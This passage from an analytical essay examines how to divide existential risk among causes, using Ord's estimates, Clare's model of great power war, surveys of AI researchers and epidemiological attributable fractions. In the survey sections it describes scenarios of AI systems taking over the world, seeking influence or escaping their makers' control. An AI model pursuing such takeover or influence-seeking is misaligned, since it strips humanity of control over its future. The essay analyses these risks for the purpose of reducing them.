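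Someone who accepts Harth's argument still needs to know about causes. If a large part of existential risk comes from nuclear winter, people can try to prevent the war, look for weapons that start fewer fires, or find ways to clear the smoke from the air. To identify these remedies, they need a description of how the catastrophe would unfold, not just nuclear war's total contribution to the risk.

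Sienicki and Sienicki go further and warn against combining different routes to an AI catastrophe into a single risk equation, because misaligned systems, deliberate misuse and reckless competition need different safeguards. They add that blocking one route can lower the risk from that route, but claims about overall risk require examining the alternatives too. This second point supports Harth, because even a complete description of one route does not show how much blocking it would reduce overall risk.

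### Risk factors

A problem can matter a great deal without being the final cause of a catastrophe. The reference entry *Existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor as anything that decreases it. Ord's examples of risk factors include global economic stagnation and a breakdown of the international order. His security factors include education, prosperity and peace between the great powers. The same thing can be both a source of risk and a risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) considers AI as a risk factor, although AI is the largest source of risk in Ord's table.

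In *The Precipice*, Ord defines the contribution of a risk factor as a difference between two probabilities. Let X be an existential catastrophe of any kind, and let f be the level of the factor, such as the amount of tension between great powers. Write f_sq for its level in the status quo and f_min for its minimum. The contribution of the factor is then

Pr(X | f = f_sq) − Pr(X | f = f_min).

The first term is total existential risk as things stand, and the second is what that risk would be if the factor were at its minimum. In Harth's example, climate change contributes 26 − 16 = 10 points. The formula covers every route from the factor to a catastrophe, so nobody has to decide which of several causes was the real one. It also lets people compare risk factors with risks on the same scale.

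Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty earlier. Assigning each death to one cause overlooks that many diseases have several. Studies of the global burden of disease therefore compare people's present exposure to a risk factor such as tobacco with the exposure that would minimize the population's risk, whether or not it is achievable in practice. Epidemiologists can check these comparisons against millions of deaths among people with high and low exposure, but no such data exist for existential catastrophes. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* lists doubts about Ord's methods, including how anyone could estimate causal effects on an event with little or no precedent and how to allow for correlations between factors.

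The formula measures the difference a factor makes only if it is read as what Greaves calls imaging. When the factor is tension, this means supposing that something lowers the tension and changes nothing else apart from the consequences. The vertical bars in the formula usually mean "given that", which suggests conditioning on the lower level of the factor instead. Conditioning would include the effect of wiser governments, since low tension would be evidence of them.

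Ord applies the same idea to any problem, defining its importance as the value of solving it. For an existential risk, he writes, this is usually the amount it contributes to the total. *A critique of The Precipice*, by four participants in a training programme for effective altruists, quotes this definition but then compares dangers by cause. It argues that if AI had a 1 in 6 chance of causing human extinction and an asteroid had a 1 in 100,000 chance, eliminating the risk from AI would be about 17,000 times as valuable. That holds only if neither danger has much effect on the remaining risk.

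The critique also objects that Ord gives no method for combining the probabilities in his table with considerations such as risk factors. In its example, two people argue about priorities. One puts AI first because it has the highest probability and may give no warning, and the other puts nuclear war first because it could come sooner and would leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers. Counting by difference made would settle part of this dispute, since a full estimate for nuclear war already includes the later disasters it makes more likely, but the two would still have to decide how much weight to give to timing.

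### Great power war

War between great powers is the clearest test of the method because it has no row in Ord's table. Ord asked readers to suppose that the great powers would not fight each other in the next hundred years, and to consider how much of the existential risk over that period would disappear. His answer was "something like a tenth". He estimated the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points.

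This is almost 17 times his estimate for nuclear war, and larger than his estimates for climate change and all natural risks. Adding the 1.7 points for great power war to the total of 1 in 6 would count some catastrophes twice, because his estimates for AI and engineered pandemics already include those that a war would help cause.

The researcher Stephen Clare has tried to work out where such a contribution would come from. In a model from 2022, he distinguished three pathways:

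- International tension makes other dangers worse, even if no war breaks out.
- A war causes an existential catastrophe by itself, with nuclear weapons or with something not yet invented.
- Humanity survives the war, but a victor imposes its values permanently or a second disaster destroys a weakened civilization.

The first pathway has many precedents. According to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a later profile by Clare, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, although the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for years after signing the treaty that banned them, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. In 2022, China broke off climate talks with the United States in a dispute over Taiwan. Attribution by cause would miss nearly all of this, because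 it would count a pandemic that began with an accident in a weapons laboratory under pandemics rather than great power conflict.

But tension can also make the world safer. It encourages governments to build defences, which help against accidents as well as attacks, and countries that distrust each other are less likely to all make the same mistake. Clare was so unsure of the net effect that he left the whole pathway out of his numbers.

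Clare estimated that the other two pathways together carried a 1 to 2 percent chance of an existential disaster before 2100, close to Ord's figure. More than 99 percent of that risk came from future weapons. He thought that even a war would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a permanent totalitarian order, since someone would first have to conquer the world and then make their rule impossible to escape. He gave a similar figure for a second disaster killing the survivors.

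His treatment of future weapons shows how the two ways of counting come apart. He estimated the chance of a catastrophe separately for worlds with and without a great power war, because militaries might also use a new weapon, or release it by accident, in peacetime. Take values from within his ranges. New weapons of this kind appear with 60 percent probability. In peacetime, there is a 10 percent chance that someone deploys them and a 5 percent chance that this causes an existential catastrophe. In a war, these chances are 50 and 10 percent. The probability of catastrophe is then

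- without a war: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.3 percent
- with a war: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3 percent.

Clare put the chance of a serious war between great powers by 2100 at about 35 percent. If the risk of catastrophe given such a war is 3 percent, the probability of a wartime catastrophe is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 percent, which is war's contribution when counted by cause. But the risk would be 0.3 percent even in a peaceful century, so preventing the war would lower it by only 2.7 points. Counted by difference made, war therefore contributes 0.35 × 2.7 = 0.945 points. The two figures are close because Clare thinks war makes these weapons much more dangerous. If they were equally dangerous in peacetime, wartime catastrophes would be just as common, but preventing war would not reduce the total risk.

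Several academics whom Clare consulted disliked the model and pointed out that it has no feedback from new technology to international tension. Clare added that it gives little information about how a tense world differs from a calm one. This is a central problem, because the contribution of a risk factor is supposed to measure that difference.

In his profile for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Clare estimated only the chance that a great power war will directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which he put at between 0.05 and 2 percent. For the low end, he took five ways in which a war could kill everyone, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI, and gave each about 0.005 percent, or 0.025 percent in all. For the high end, he started from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's statistical model, which extrapolates from battle deaths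 in wars since 1816. It implies a chance of at least 1 in 3,300 that any given war will cause extinction, or about 1.5 percent for fifty wars in a century. Clare thought this too high and chose 1 percent. He then doubled both ends of the range to allow for wars that humanity would survive but that would still ruin its long-term future.

Ord's 1.7 points fall within this range, but the two estimates measure different things, so neither supports the other. Clare's range covers only direct effects, while Ord's figure is meant to include the harm that great power conflict might do by other routes, such as a breakdown in cooperation that leads someone to release dangerous AI by accident. If Ord's total and the low end of Clare's range are both right, only 3 percent of the contribution is direct. At the high end, the direct effects alone would exceed Ord's total.

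Even the direct part is disputed. *Can a war cause human extinction?* argues for an annual probability of roughly 6 in 100 trillion. Clare replied that his earlier estimates were very likely too high, though he still gave some weight to the kind of model behind them and thought that a number as small as the paper's must contain an error. Part of the disagreement was about what to count. In the discussion, a defence of the tiny estimate left out the possibility of AI killing everyone during a war, because this belongs under AI risk. Leaving it out is legitimate in a count by cause, provided that the AI count includes it, but would be a mistake in an estimate of how much safer the world would be without great power wars.

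War can contribute a lot to existential risk without being the best problem to work on. Reducing tension would reduce several risks at once, but Clare guesses that lowering the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than lowering a specific risk, such as a biotechnology catastrophe, by the same amount.

### Overlapping scenarios in a survey of AI researchers

Some of the same difficulties arise within a single source of risk. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers who worked on the safety or governance of AI, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) summarizes the results. The respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then estimate the probability of each of five scenarios:

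- A single hostile system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.
- Many systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- Systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a war between humans that would otherwise not have ended in catastrophe.
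- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent, and "other scenarios" received 20 percent. Respondents disagreed despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey combined both ways of counting. It defined a catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, which is a test of the difference AI makes. A reader pointed out that if nobody had built advanced AI by 2050 and a nuclear war then destroyed civilization, this would count as a catastrophe due to AI, provided that a well-aligned system would have prevented the war. The organizers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases but admitted they should have told the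 respondents.

Within this broad class, the survey asked people to sort catastrophes by cause, but the causes overlapped. For example, a state might misuse AI in a war that AI had made possible, while its systems were pursuing badly chosen goals. To prevent double counting, the organizers wrote exclusions into the scenario descriptions. Misuse excluded catastrophes in wars that would not have happened without AI, and the scenario about easily measured goals excluded cases in which either kind of takeover also occurred. Different exclusions would have changed the probabilities even if respondents' beliefs about the world had stayed the same. Several respondents still objected that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. The organizers had tried to resolve this while testing the survey, but one tester asked them to reverse a change that another had suggested.

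One disaster can also prevent another by happening first. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* expressed surprise that war and misuse had not scored higher, because people could destroy civilization with ordinary AI before anyone built a superintelligent system. The same effect may explain why 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the scenario of a single hostile system since their first year in the field. They may have found it just as plausible but come to think something else would probably happen first. If so, preventing the earlier disasters would make a takeover more likely than the survey's estimate.

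One reader tried to derive priorities from the survey results by matching each scenario with the field of work that would prevent it, and calculated that work on cooperation was half as important as work on the hardest part of alignment. One of the organizers replied that fields and scenarios do not correspond one to one, since some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. To measure how much cooperation matters, respondents would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe with and without it. The researchers surveyed did answer one question like this. Astral Codex Ten reports that their median estimate for an AI catastrophe was about 10 percent, rising to about 25 percent if nobody makes a directed effort to prevent one.

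## What counts as solving the problem

A loss share compares the expected value of the future as things stand with its expected value if the problem were solved, so it has no definite value until someone specifies what "solved" means. "Alignment is solved" could mean that no AI system ever turns against its makers, that researchers have published a method for preventing this, or that governments have banned the systems that might do it. These outcomes have different expected values, so alignment's share depends on which one is meant. Two people may agree about every danger but quote different shares because they mean different things by "solved".

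### Which harms belong to the problem

Christiano's 10 percent counts only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and, as he told AI Impacts, it "wasn't even trying to do what we want". He had explained this definition a year earlier, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), by comparing an AI to a human assistant. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned if he is trying to do what his employer wants. An aligned AI can likewise misunderstand an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, make a moral mistake, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano prefers to leave such errors out of the definition because he thinks many of them are much less urgent and will probably need quite different techniques.

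Ord's "unaligned AI" may cover much more. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird lists five kinds of danger that the estimate of 1 in 10 might include:

- systems that are not even trying to follow their operators' instructions or values
- systems that are trying to, but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that successfully serve their operators, who are malicious or hungry for power
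- systems that serve the values humanity thinks it has, which differ from what people would value after reflection
- systems with no goals of their own that destabilize the world as a by-product, for example by upsetting nuclear strategy.

Only the first item matches Christiano's definition. If Ord's 1 in 10 covers only part of the list, he may consider the other dangers negligible, or he may consider them substantial and have left them out. In the first case, the other dangers would have to be very small, because his table includes a risk of one in a billion. In the second, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher than 1 in 10.

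Aird tentatively thinks that each of the first four dangers may contribute substantially, and that none matters more than the other three combined. If he is right, and if Ord's figure covers everything on the list, systems that are not trying to obey account for at most half of Ord's 1 in 10, or 5 percentage points. Ord's figure and Christiano's 10 percent therefore match only by coincidence. Ord's is the probability of a catastrophe within a century from a possibly broad class of dangers, while Christiano's is an expected loss from a narrow class with no time limit.

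*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also suggests that how broadly the problem is defined makes a large difference. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, the median respondent assigned a total probability of 50 percent to the three scenarios in which misaligned systems take control of the future. The rest went to war, misuse and scenarios the organizers had not listed. If all these catastrophes are equally bad and preventing one kind does not change the probability of the others, "AI" accounts for about twice as much risk as "misaligned AI".

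A broad scope can also include damage other than a takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken economic and political structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Systems that do exactly what their owners want could cause much of this harm, so solving Christiano's problem might not prevent it.

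The right scope depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to allow advanced AI at all needs to consider every way it could go wrong, including misuse and gradual decline. The narrow definition is more useful to a laboratory choosing a research project, because a single line of research might solve the narrow problem but could not solve all the others.

### Whether anyone has to use the solution

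A solution prevents nothing if the people who build AI ignore it. A May 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, bears on how much this matters. He sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organizations, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, one because of too little technical research on AI safety and the other because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

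For the question about research, Bensinger asked respondents to imagine a world as similar as possible to ours, except that it put a huge effort into technical safety. For example, a technology for running human minds on computers might let ten thousand leading researchers work together for 200 subjective years, well before anyone built human-level AI, without changing anything else. He did not want respondents to compare the actual future with one in which God handed humanity a perfect program.

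| Cause of the drastic loss | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research | about 30% | 20% |
| AI not doing what its deployers intended | about 40% | 30% |

The individual answers show the same tendency. Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 29 gave a higher probability for AI misbehaving than for too little research, 9 gave the same for both, and 5 gave a lower one. Most respondents apparently thought some of the danger would remain even after an enormous research effort.

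They explained why in their comments. One person, who answered 10 percent for research and 12 percent for misbehaviour, wrote that the builders of AI might not follow the recommendations from the research. Another, who answered 26 and 66 percent, gave three reasons for the gap: developers might implement a solution badly or not at all, safe systems might always be less capable and so lose out to unsafe ones, and the problem might be impossible to solve. A third, who answered 20 and 90 percent, described enough technical research as necessary but far from sufficient.

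Respondents disagreed about whether research that nobody uses counts as solving the problem. One, who answered 68 percent for research, included cases in which some people do enough research but others don't know about it, don't care or apply it wrongly. Another answered 15 percent, assuming that the ten thousand researchers would hand over a blueprint that the builders might not follow. This person would answer about 30 percent if the researchers built the first system themselves, even with the same beliefs about how dangerous AI is.

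The question about misbehaviour did not specify what the world would be like if the problem were solved. One respondent asked whether to compare the actual future with one in which systems somehow do what their deployers want, or with one in which humanity makes a serious effort to achieve this. Another answered 50 percent but said the figure might be more like 15 percent on a narrow reading. The 50 percent figure included futures that fall short because nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI.

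Bensinger asked for the probability of a drastic loss, not the expected loss, so these results cannot be read as loss shares. A reader suggested that asking for the expected fraction of the future's value lost might have been better. The averages also depend heavily on who replied. For misbehaviour, the mean answer was 80 percent among respondents who said they worked at MIRI and 21 percent among those who said they worked at OpenAI.

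The survey that Clarke and colleagues ran nine months earlier covered a broader class of AI catastrophes, yet its median was only about 10 percent. Its respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and two above 90 percent, which may have lowered their answers, and fewer of them came from MIRI. The difference between one person's two answers is therefore better evidence about the effect of specifying the solved world than the difference between the two surveys.

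In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates having a solution from benefiting from it. He counts the problem as solved once someone has built superintelligent agents and can safely put their main abilities to good use, without humanity having lost control in the meantime. The problem still counts as solved if the agents could cure cancer but nobody asks them to, or if a totalitarian regime uses them mostly for bad purposes.

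Under this definition, alignment counts as solved once one developer succeeds, even if that success comes too late. A rogue system built by someone else may already be out of control, or the safe method may be too slow to compete with reckless rivals. Solving alignment in this sense might therefore raise the expected value of the future very little, even if misaligned AI were the greatest danger. Its small loss share would then result from the undemanding definition rather than from a low risk from AI.

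Carlsmith also describes stricter standards. A solution might have to work for the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build, allow careful developers to keep pace with extremely reckless ones, or prevent loss of control forever. He does not require any of this, partly because people who had solved the problem in his sense would have safe, superintelligent help with the rest. His standard is sensible for guiding research. But a claim that the alignment problem makes the future 10 percent worse normally assumes that, once the problem is solved, misaligned AI no longer does any damage. For that to be true, the solution has to spread to everyone who could build a dangerous system and keep working as the systems improve.

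### What else changes when the solution arrives

Some ways of solving a problem also change other things. In his climate example, Harth had in mind less warming, and so fewer wars over refugees, while ChristianKl, the commenter who objected to the example, was thinking of "weather magic".

The amount of risk attributed to climate change depends on how people solve it. In Harth's invented example, total existential risk is 26 percent. Cheap clean energy would stop the warming and lower the total to 16 percent, all of it from nuclear winter, so climate change would contribute 10 points. Control of the weather would also let people undo the cooling after a nuclear war, so the total would fall to zero and climate change would contribute 26 points. Suppose instead that governments stopped the warming by shutting down most industry, and that the resulting poverty made war more likely, raising the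 risk of nuclear winter from 16 to 22 percent. Climate change would then contribute 4 points.

The cleanest way to define a problem's share of existential risk is to suppose the problem is gone and count only the consequences of its absence. For climate change, this includes fewer wars over refugees, which follow from a stable climate however people achieve it, but excludes the ability to undo a nuclear winter, which comes from the particular tool used to stabilize the climate. This definition gives climate change 10 points in Harth's example. But nobody can remove a problem without using some method, so anyone choosing between actual policies has to add the method's side effects back in.

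Alignment raises the same issue. One way to prevent misaligned superintelligence is not to build superintelligent agents, which Carlsmith calls avoiding the problem. If humanity stays in control but forgoes the main benefits of superintelligence, he calls the outcome a "costly non-failure". Humanity could lose less if it got most of those benefits elsewhere, such as from narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds.

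Solving alignment could also give people safe superintelligent systems, which Carlsmith expects could help with other existential risks, cooperation between governments and the design of the next generation of AI. If the solved world includes this help, part of the risk from pandemics or war counts toward alignment's share, because people could have used trustworthy AI to avert it. A ban on superintelligence would provide no such help, so it would leave those risks unchanged.

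Some of Bensinger's respondents had trouble keeping the rest of the world fixed. One argued that a civilization willing to pause everything for two centuries' worth of research would have enough slack to remove most of the existential risk from AI anyway. Another suspected that a world with so much safety research would also put far more effort into governance and ethics. Both treated the research effort as evidence about the kind of society that would make it, which Greaves calls conditioning. Bensinger's instruction that nothing else changes calls for imaging, in which the researchers are added and society otherwise stays the same.

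Another respondent gave 10 percent for losses from too little research but only 5 percent for losses from misbehaving AI, reasoning that a truly massive research effort might use AI to fix coordination failures, including those that lead to nuclear war. Imaging does not exclude this benefit, since it would be a legitimate consequence of the research. But the 10 percent then measures the value of a very powerful research programme, and only part of it is a loss due to misaligned AI.

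### How far back the accounting goes

Even with a clear method, someone has to decide which later disasters to attribute to the problem. Christiano told Filan that he expects AI to speed up history, so that changes that would have taken hundreds of years happen in only a couple. If one of those changes were a devastating nuclear war, people watching from outside would think that "our crazy AI started a nuclear war". But for the AI systems running most of civilization, the war would come after many generations of change and be one of many coordination failures along the way.

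Christiano compared this to treating nuclear war as a risk of the industrial revolution. He thought that accounting would be reasonable, but that it would also make a great many future risks count as AI risks. He tended to see them as problems for the civilization that humanity will become. He distinguished them from dangers tied to the early transition, when AI is not yet competent enough to help much and people have to do the work. Misalignment is one of these dangers. Another is that AI may change how people talk to each other and work out what they want, leading them to values they would not have endorsed at the start.

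The counterfactual measure can be applied to the industrial revolution, but the result depends on which world counts as solved. If the revolution had never happened, there would be no nuclear weapons, but also no modern medicine and no prospect of deflecting an asteroid. The future might well be worth less than it is now, which would make the loss share negative. If "solved" means that industry developed without producing nuclear weapons, the share is positive, but it is the same as the share of nuclear weapons.

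Christiano's 2023 estimates show how quickly the total grows as more outcomes are counted. He put the probability that AI systems built by humans take over at 15 percent, or 22 percent including cases in which those systems do not take over but build smarter ones that later do. He gave a 46 percent probability that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in any way within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of the additional 24 points, 9 came from most people dying from causes other than takeover, such as a more destructive war, and 15 from failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

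He would not describe all of these as risks "from AI", though he doubted that the distinction would comfort most people. He also warned that the numbers were very rough and changed from day to day. Still, the largest is about three times the smallest, even though the same person gave all three at the same time. Eliminating the 15 percent risk would require people to align the AI systems they build themselves, while eliminating the 46 percent risk would require the whole transition to advanced AI to go well.

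The accounting can also include disasters that happen because AI arrives too late, such as a nuclear war that well-aligned AI would have prevented. A reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* objected that this combines the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little. The organizers replied that in both cases humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. The reader answered that those decisions would be very different, since one danger might call for stopping AI research and the other for funding more of it. The objection is sound if the number is meant to guide policy, because a large combined share would show that decisions about AI matter a great deal but not which decisions to make.

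For practical purposes, it makes sense to trace a risk back no further than the earliest decision that someone can still change. Nobody can now redirect the industrial revolution, so attributing nuclear war to it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. People can still influence how and when they hand work over to AI, so anyone deciding how fast to proceed has good reason to include the wars and dystopias that a hasty transition might cause. Someone designing a training method for the next generation of systems doesn't have that influence and can leave them out.

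### One problem with three shares

Suppose there is currently a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI destroys everything, and that the future is worth 72 if it doesn't, on a scale where the best achievable future is worth 100. The expected value of the future is then 0.75 × 72 = 54. We can compare this with three worlds in which the problem is solved.

In one scenario, the danger vanishes because every powerful AI system tries to do what its makers want. In another, researchers publish a reliable method in time, but developers adopt it in only three quarters of the cases that would otherwise have ended in disaster. The chance of disaster falls to 6.25 percent. In the last, governments permanently ban powerful AI. The ban works, but people go without new medicines and better defences against other dangers, so the future is worth 60 instead of 72.

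| Solved world | Chance of disaster from misaligned AI | Value if there is no such disaster | Expected value of the solved world | Loss share of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger vanishes | 0% | 72 | 72 | 18/72 = 25% |
| A solution is known but not always used | 6.25% | 72 | 67.5 | 13.5/67.5 = 20% |
| A permanent ban | 0% | 60 | 60 | 6/60 = 10% |

The 25 percent is the right figure for comparing alignment as a whole with other problems, when research, regulation and persuasion can all contribute to solving it. The 20 percent suits a foundation that pays for technical research and has no influence over developers. If researchers found the method, getting every developer to use it would be worth a further 4.5 points, so a regulator who could require its use should look at that gap. The 10 percent is relevant to legislators considering a ban, but it depends as much on the benefits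 the ban would give up as on the danger it would remove. If life without powerful AI were worth only 50, the ban would lower the expected value of the future, and alignment's share would be −8 percent even though the ban removed the danger.

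## Do the shares add up to the whole?

A list of risks can be read as a pie chart only if no catastrophe appears under two headings and the headings together cover every catastrophe. Ord's total for the next hundred years is about 17 percent, and *Critical review of The Precipice* describes him as attributing roughly ten of those points to unaligned AI. Subtracting to get about seven points for everything else relies on both conditions, and either can fail without the other. The items may overlap, so that their numbers add up to more or less than the total, and the list may leave out dangers that nobody thought to include.

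### Two independent risks

Suppose humanity faces only two independent dangers. An engineered pandemic has a 20 percent chance of destroying everything, and misaligned AI has a 50 percent chance. Every future that escapes both is worth 100. Humanity survives with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent, so total existential risk is 60 percent and the expected value of the future is 40.

The stand-alone probabilities, 20% and 50%, add up to 70%. Solving pandemics alone would raise the expected value from 40 to 50, and solving alignment alone would raise it from 40 to 80, so the gains add up to only 50 points. Neither sum matches the 60 points gained by solving both.

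The discrepancy comes from futures that contain both dangers. Of every 100 possible futures, 40 are safe, 10 contain only a deadly pandemic, 40 contain only deadly AI, and 10 contain both, either of which would destroy humanity on its own. Adding the stand-alone probabilities counts those last 10 futures twice. Adding the point gains leaves them out, because solving one problem doesn't save a future that the other would still destroy.

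The loss shares are 10/50 = 20 percent for pandemics and 40/80 = 50 percent for AI, the same as the stand-alone probabilities. Adding them makes no sense because they are shares of different totals, 50 and 80. But multiplying what each problem leaves intact, (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, gives the chance of survival. This works because solving pandemics multiplies the value of the future by 1.25 whether or not people have solved alignment, raising it from 40 to 50 if they haven't and from 80 to 100 if they have.

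Loss shares can therefore add up to more than 100 percent without contradiction. If the two risks were 60 and 70 percent, the loss shares would add up to 130 percent, and humanity would still have a 12 percent chance of survival. Loss shares don't add up to the whole even when the dangers don't overlap. If the original two dangers could never threaten the same future, total risk would be 70 percent, and the point gains of 20 and 50 would add up to exactly that. The loss shares would be 20/50 and 50/80, or 40 and 62.5 percent, which add up to 102.5 percent.

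Overlap matters much less when the risks are small. Two independent risks of 10 percent combine to a total risk of 19 percent. Their stand-alone probabilities add up to 20 percent, and the gains from removing each one alone add up to 18 percentage points. In an online discussion of work by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths on reducing several such risks at once, Elga agreed that the interaction between risks makes very little difference when all are close to zero, a point Ord also makes in *The Precipice*. A commenter replied that 10 percent is low enough for this to hold.

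### Blaming whichever risk strikes first

Assigning each catastrophe to the danger that strikes first makes the numbers add up. If the pandemic would come early in the century and AI late, the pandemic destroys 20 futures out of 100, and AI destroys half of the remaining 80, which is 40. These sum to 60, the total number of ruined futures, because each one is counted only once, under the event that ruined it.

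Yet solving pandemics would save only 10 of the 20 futures, because AI would destroy the other 10. Counting by first cause gives the right gain for AI, because the futures AI destroys have already escaped the pandemic. The method overstates the value of removing early dangers, and its results depend on which danger comes first. If AI came first, it would destroy 50 futures and the pandemic would destroy only 10. News that AI was coming sooner than expected could therefore halve the pandemic's share, even if pandemics were just as dangerous as before.

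Ord's table can be read in two ways. If each row is the chance that a source will be the first to cause an existential catastrophe, the rows should add up to his total, but they add up to 19 percent and his total is 1 in 6, or 16.7 percent. If the rows are stand-alone probabilities of independent dangers, multiplying the chances of escaping each one implies a total risk of 17.8 percent. Overlap would then explain about half of the gap. The rest could easily come from Ord's rounding or from a tendency for the dangers to threaten the same futures.

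Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* separates etiologic cases (all the cases an exposure causes) from excess cases (the ones that would not otherwise have occurred). If a smoker dies of lung cancer at 60 but would otherwise have died of something else at 61, then in a study that follows people to age 65, smoking caused his death but did not add to the number of deaths. The excess fraction is therefore a lower bound for the etiologic fraction, just as the pandemic's gain of 10 is lower than the 20 futures it ruins.

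The share attributed to a cause also depends on how long the study runs. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, point out that smokers and nonsmokers all die eventually, so over a long enough period no excess deaths remain to attribute to smoking. They avoid this by comparing death rates instead of the risk of ever dying. Using expected value does something similar for existential risk, because it counts the good centuries gained by preventing an early catastrophe, even if a later one is bound to follow.

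### When the gains exceed the total or fall short of it

Independent risks lie between two extremes. At one extreme, a catastrophe happens only if both of its causes occur. In Harth's story of a nuclear war and a virus, humanity would have recovered from either alone. If this sequence has a probability of 10 percent, preventing either the war or the virus lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. The two gains add up to 20 points, twice the total risk. If a catastrophe needed three causes, the gains would add up to three times the total risk.

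At the other extreme, two causes always occur together and either is enough. Two laboratories might train their most powerful systems by the same faulty method, so that both lose control in 10 percent of futures, and either failure alone would be fatal. Correcting the method at one laboratory would not reduce the risk, because the other would still cause the disaster. The separate gains therefore add up to zero, although correcting the method at both would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points. *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) gives the example of ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model when the first copy already does all the damage. If any one of them had refrained, the damage would have been the same.

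A general rule covers these cases if all surviving futures are equally good and solving a problem never causes a catastrophe. Each future that ends in catastrophe gets a count of the problems whose solution alone would have prevented it. The point gains sum to more than total existential risk if the average count is above one, to less if it is below one, and to exactly that risk if it is one.

With two problems and no other dangers, the rule becomes a simple formula. Let d be the probability of a catastrophe that solving either problem would prevent, and r the probability of one that people could prevent only by solving both. Then

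sum of point gains = total risk + d − r.

For the pandemic and AI, d is 0 and r is 10, so the gains sum to 60 − 10 = 50. In Harth's climate example, 9 points of risk need both climate change and nuclear war, so the gains of 10 and 25 sum to 35, which is 9 more than the total risk of 26. The sum of the stand-alone probabilities is off by the same amount in the opposite direction, because it equals total risk + r − d.

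The separate gains can add up to the total even when the problems are thoroughly entangled, as they do when d and r are both 10. A better test of whether the problems are separate is whether solving one changes the gain from solving the other. After people solve pandemics, solving alignment gains 50 points instead of 40, so the separate gains fall short of the total. In Harth's story, preventing the virus gains nothing once people have prevented the war, so the separate gains exceed the total.

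### How epidemiologists divide a disease

The attributable fraction of a disease is the proportion of cases that would disappear if an exposure, such as smoking, were absent. This fraction corresponds to a problem's point gain divided by total risk. Levine (2006) explains in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that the fractions for different exposures usually add up to more than 100 percent, because a single case can have several causes and removing any one of them would have prevented it. If a man with high blood pressure and high cholesterol has a heart attack, it may count towards the fractions for both.

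Epidemiologists have disagreed about whether attributable fractions may sum to more than one. Columbia Public Health cites *Why population attributable fractions can sum to more than one* (Rowe, Powell and Flanders, 2004) as accepting such sums. They mislead only people who treat the fractions as non-overlapping shares of the disease, when each fraction estimates how much disease would be prevented by removing one exposure.

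Lee and Wu's study of oral cancer among men in Taiwan shows how large the overlap can be. They attribute 19.7 percent of deaths to smoking alone, 18.5 percent to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1 percent to the combination, and the remaining 34.7 percent to neither. Eliminating smoking would therefore prevent 46.8 percent of the deaths, and eliminating betel quid 45.6 percent. These shares add up to 92.4 percent, but eliminating both habits would prevent only 65.3 percent, because the sum double-counts the 27.1 percent attributed to the combination.

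They also consider cancer of the oesophagus, for which a worldwide study gave these fractions: smoking 39.1 percent, alcohol 31.8, a diet low in fruit 19.0, high body mass index 18.6 and chewing tobacco 7.3. The sum is 115.8 percent, which seems to leave no room for any other cause. But if the five factors are independent and their effects multiply, the proportion of deaths that would remain without them is

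0.609 × 0.682 × 0.810 × 0.814 × 0.927 = 25.4 percent.

Lee and Wu admit that these assumptions are difficult to check.

The calculation looks like the one for the pandemic and AI, except that the factors multiply the amount of disease instead of the chance of survival. Eliminating smoking reduces deaths from this cancer by 39.1 percent whether or not people still drink, so it prevents fewer deaths if they have already stopped drinking. The separate gains from eliminating smoking and drinking therefore add up to more than the gain from eliminating both. For the two existential risks, the separate gains add up to less than the gain from solving both, because solving pandemics multiplies the chance of survival by 1.25 and so saves more futures if people have already solved alignment.

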